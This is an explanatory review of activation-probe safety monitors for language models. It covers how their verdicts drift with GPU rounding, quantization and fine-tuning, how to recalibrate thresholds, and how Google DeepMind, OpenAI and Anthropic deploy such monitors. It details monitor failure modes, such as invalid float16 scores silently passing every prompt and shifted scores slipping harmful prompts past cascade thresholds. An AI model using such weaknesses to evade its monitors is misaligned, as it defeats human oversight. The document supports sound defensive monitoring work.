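Activations vary slightly even when nobody updates the model, because GPUs round numbers differently depending on how many requests they process together (the batch size) and how many bits they use for each number. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on 768 probes for film-review sentiment and spam in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri trained each probe in one configuration and ran it in the others.

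At the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of the probes' verdicts changed. During text generation, 2.8% did, mainly because the generated text changed. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size altered rounding enough that a quarter of the paired runs had different tokens by the 20th token. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the text had diverged, but in only 0.12–0.15% where the tokens matched.

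Overall accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because errors in one direction cancelled errors in the other. Comparing a monitor's verdicts prompt by prompt is therefore a better way to check it after a change.

One configuration failed completely because Gemma-3-4B's activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number the float16 format can hold. Every activation recorded from the middle layer onwards was invalid. In most programming languages, testing whether an invalid number exceeds a threshold returns "false", so a simple monitor would let every prompt through. A monitor should therefore treat an invalid score as an alarm.

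### Quantization and fine-tuning

Duan tested larger changes, quantization and LoRA fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B chat models. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, and LoRA trains small matrices added to the weights. Duan trained probes to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse, then ran them unchanged on the updated models. The 2,520 tests covered six layers per model.

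| Update | Median change in AUROC | Tests where AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | Tests where AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The drop in AUROC depended as much on the concept being probed as on the update. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of the tests for personal information but only 8% of those for refusal. The personal-information probes were also the weakest before the update, with a median AUROC of 0.85.

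A small drop in AUROC can matter at the low false-alarm rates that monitors need. For high-stakes situations, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the median share of cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 11.7 percentage points. Resetting the threshold can't recover that loss, because the share is already measured with the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate.

Duan's probes lost much more AUROC than those in Shire and Kim's study. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference. Duan averaged over six fixed layers, some of them probably poor ones for detecting the concept, while Shire and Kim's main comparisons used a layer selected for the probe.

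### One update from start to finish

Suppose a company monitors requests to a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and plans to replace the model with a fine-tuned version. The company sets the monitor's threshold to flag 1% of benign requests.

Before the switch, the company runs a set of unlabelled text through the old model and saves the activations. At 16 bits per number, 20,000 vectors take about 164 MB per layer. It also saves several thousand benign prompts from its own traffic, with their scores, and a few hundred labelled examples. It then runs the same text through the new model, with the same prompt format, token position and numerical precision. If each model wrote its own text, differences in the text would also change the activations. Running the old model twice with different batch sizes shows how much the activations differ from rounding alone. Khatri found that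 this difference was typically about 1% of the activation vector's length in bfloat16.

The next step is to measure drift along the monitor's own direction. Suppose the benign scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the old model, and have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.2 in the new one. If they are roughly normal, the old threshold now flags

1 − Φ((2.33 − 0.6) / 1.2) ≈ 7.5%

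of benign prompts. Shire and Kim tested a check that also uses only the mean and standard deviation of scores on stored benign prompts. Across many layers, it flagged 92% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 90% of the others. A rule based on AUROC flagged only 2% of the damaged cases. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for any difference between two distributions, caught more of the damage than the mean-and-spread check but cleared only 54% of the harmless cases.

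The company can now try to adapt the old direction w by fitting an alignment map M from the new activations to the old ones and using Mᵀw in place of w. It should keep the unchanged direction as a second candidate, because the map can also make the probe worse. Duan reports that alignment repaired all 111 failed probes that needed it in a set of 216 tests. But the standard for a repair was fairly low. According to Shire and Kim, a probe passed if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, so one that fell from 0.95 to 0.75 would count as repaired at 0.85.

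A monitor that uses an alignment map still needs a new threshold. When Shire and Kim used ridge regression for the map, the false-alarm rate at the old threshold missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. With a Procrustes map, it missed by that much in 13 of 27. One possible reason is that regression predictions vary less than the values they predict. If a map explains 80% of the variance in benign scores, the standard deviation of the predicted scores is 0.89 times that of the originals, which alone would lower a 1% false-alarm rate to about 0.5%.

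To reset the threshold, the company scores benign prompts with the new model and puts the threshold just below the highest 1% of scores. Shire and Kim found that this returned the average false-alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the first phase of their study. With 2,000 prompts, the true false-alarm rate will typically differ from 1% by about 0.2 percentage points, and with 10,000 by about 0.1.

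The prompts should resemble the monitor's real traffic, since Alpman and Altun got far more false alarms than they were targeting when the benign prompts came from a different dataset. But unfiltered traffic contains some of the cases the monitor should catch. If 2% of requests are harmful and score higher than everything else, flagging the top 1% of traffic would miss half of them. Stored prompts that someone has already checked avoid this problem, as long as they still represent current traffic.

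Finally, the company tests the monitor on its labelled examples. Suppose the old monitor caught 190 of 200 harmful prompts, and the new one, with its threshold reset, catches 150. At a rate of 95%, sampling error on 200 prompts is about 1.5 percentage points, so a fall to 75% is a real loss. The company can then use the class gap and the spread to choose which repair to try. A fall from 95% to 93% would be too small to interpret from these totals, though a prompt-by-prompt comparison could still show which prompts the two monitors classified differently.

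A company with many monitors may not have time to test them all at once after a model update. Duan trained models to predict how much performance each probe would lose, using information available before the update, such as the type of update and the probe's original performance. In three of four settings, these predictions ranked the losses better than simple averages from past updates did, so they could help a company decide which monitors to test first.

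### Choosing a detector

Most simple detectors take very little compute to run. The figures in the table below are for a 32-layer model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, which itself takes about 8 billion multiplications per token to run.

| Detector | Multiplications per token | Main use of labels | Evidence when the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 4,096 | Fit the direction | Often survives updates, but less reliable between unrelated models |
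| Mean difference | 4,096 | Compute the class averages | Often transfers best between unrelated models if it works well in the original |
| SAE with 131,072 features | About 540 million | Choose the features | The dictionary often survives fine-tuning, but features can respond to different inputs |
| Ten-dimensional subspace | 40,960 | Fit ten weights | Indirect |
| Average of one probe per layer | 131,072 | Fit 32 directions | Not yet tested |

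*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared logistic probes and mean differences within one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Bajwa and Poesio tested each method both on the last token alone and by averaging the scores of all tokens. A fifth detector was a logistic probe that learned how much weight to give each token. Logistic probes detected deception and high-stakes situations better, while the mean difference detected sycophancy better. Bajwa and Poesio attribute part of that reversal to the data.

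The best layer and the best way of combining tokens also varied with the behaviour, so no default is safe. The choice should depend on labelled examples that differ from the training data, as in Bajwa and Poesio's main comparisons. They also found that 53% of the tokens in a high-stakes training example belonged to the chat template and were the same in both classes, which diluted the average until those tokens were removed. An update that changes the template could therefore disturb a monitor that averages over every token, even if the model still represents the concept in the same way.

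SAE features take more compute than probes because whether one feature is active depends on the others, so the monitor has to compute them all. This adds about 7% to the compute needed to run the model. A monitor could use a single encoder direction with no more compute than a probe, but it would ignore the other features' effect on it. Probes have usually been the better detectors, so the main benefit of SAE features is that people can inspect what activates them.

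A monitor can allow for some shift by using a subspace rather than a single direction. It keeps, say, ten directions in which the concept has appeared at different layers or in different versions of the model. After an update, someone fits ten new weights rather than 4,096, which takes far fewer labelled examples. Refitting can still be necessary because the old weights can fail, as they would in the lighthouse example. The extra directions can also introduce shortcuts, such as the reliance on topic in the preference experiments.

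### Averaging scores over layers

A monitor can also read many layers at once. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate logistic probe at every layer and averaged their scores to predict whether a statement was true or whether a model's answer would contain an error. This avoids the problem of transferring a direction between layers of the same model, because each probe is used only at the layer where it was trained.

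Guo and colleagues compared the average of the layer scores with the single layer that did best on the training data. The average had a higher AUROC in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.006 to 0.052. They also tried learning a weight for each layer by applying the discriminant formula to the layer scores instead of the activations. With the full training data, this made almost no difference (a mean AUROC of 0.896, against 0.897 for equal weights). With one sixteenth of the data, the learned weights did worse than equal weights in every case, by up to 0.092. Learning the weights requires estimating how the layers' errors vary together, which takes more examples than the small gain justifies.

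Averaging helps by reducing the noise in the scores. If each of L layers has scores with a within-class standard deviation of 1, and every pair of layers has correlation ρ, their average has a standard deviation of

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/L).

With 32 layers and a correlation of 0.8, this is 0.90, so most of the noise remains.

The same arithmetic suggests that if an update raised the scores at one layer by three standard deviations, a monitor that reads only that layer would go from flagging 1% of benign prompts to 75%, while one that averages all 32 layers would flag only 1.3%. If the update instead raised the scores at every layer by one standard deviation, the single-layer monitor would flag 9% and the averaging monitor 11%. The averaging monitor would flag more because its scores have a narrower spread, so the same shift carries more of them over the threshold. Layer averaging should therefore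 protect against local changes but not against drift that many layers share. Guo and colleagues did not test layer averaging on an updated model.

### When to retrain

If labelled examples are available, retraining the probe on the new model is usually the best repair. It corrects for rotation of both the concept and irrelevant variation, and it doesn't depend on an alignment map. If the concept depends only on the text, such as whether a request is harmful, the old labels remain valid. Retraining then only requires running the same examples through the new model, saving the activations and fitting the probe again. In Alpman and Altun's tests, a new probe needed fewer than 60 labelled examples to match a transferred mean difference.

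Labels are useful even when a label-free detector exists. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose individual MLP neurons as detectors of harmful text without using labelled examples. The neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar text but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labels.

Labels that describe the model's own behaviour, such as sycophancy, are no longer valid once the model changes, so someone has to collect and label new responses. That may be slow for a rare behaviour such as deliberate deception, and the monitor has to work in the meantime. The training data may also be missing because its owner deleted private conversations or shared only the finished probe. A company that serves hundreds of customized versions of a model may have the labels but no time to retrain and test every monitor for each one.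 In these cases, an alignment map and a new threshold are the best available substitutes for retraining, and even a few labelled examples are worth keeping for the final test.

A retrained probe still needs that test. It might learn a different shortcut than the old probe did, and its scores will have a different scale, so the old threshold doesn't apply.

### Monitors in use

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind them. The main difficulty was a shift in the inputs rather than the model. Probes trained on short prompts failed on very long ones. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in long prompts, because the harmful request was a tiny part of the text. Taking the maximum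 of a moving average reduced the miss rate to 2% but flagged 14% of harmless long prompts.

The selected probe passes each activation through a small neural network, computes weighted averages over groups of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts, although it had trained only on short prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. Using validation data to choose the best of 100 training runs with different random seeds lowered the test error a little, but changing the probe's design helped far more.

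Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold by minimizing a weighted sum of errors, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions. Repeating this after a model update would require labelled attacks as well as benign prompts, while resetting the threshold to a target false-alarm rate would require only benign prompts.

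A probe can also pass uncertain cases to a stronger monitor. In the Gemini experiments, the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model used as a classifier. Sending 8% of prompts on to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though with wide error bars. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar arrangement into the probe itself. Its detector starts as a linear probe and adds terms that multiply several coordinates together, but only when the simpler score is unclear. Both arrangements treat scores between a lower and an upper threshold as unclear. If an update shifts the scores, harmful prompts can fall below the lower threshold and never reach the stronger check, so both thresholds need resetting.

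OpenAI also puts activation probes first in its internal system for detecting misaligned behaviour. Its report *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the probes as "Layer 0", followed by a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response.

Anthropic's interpretability team expects monitors that read activations to become more important, because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.
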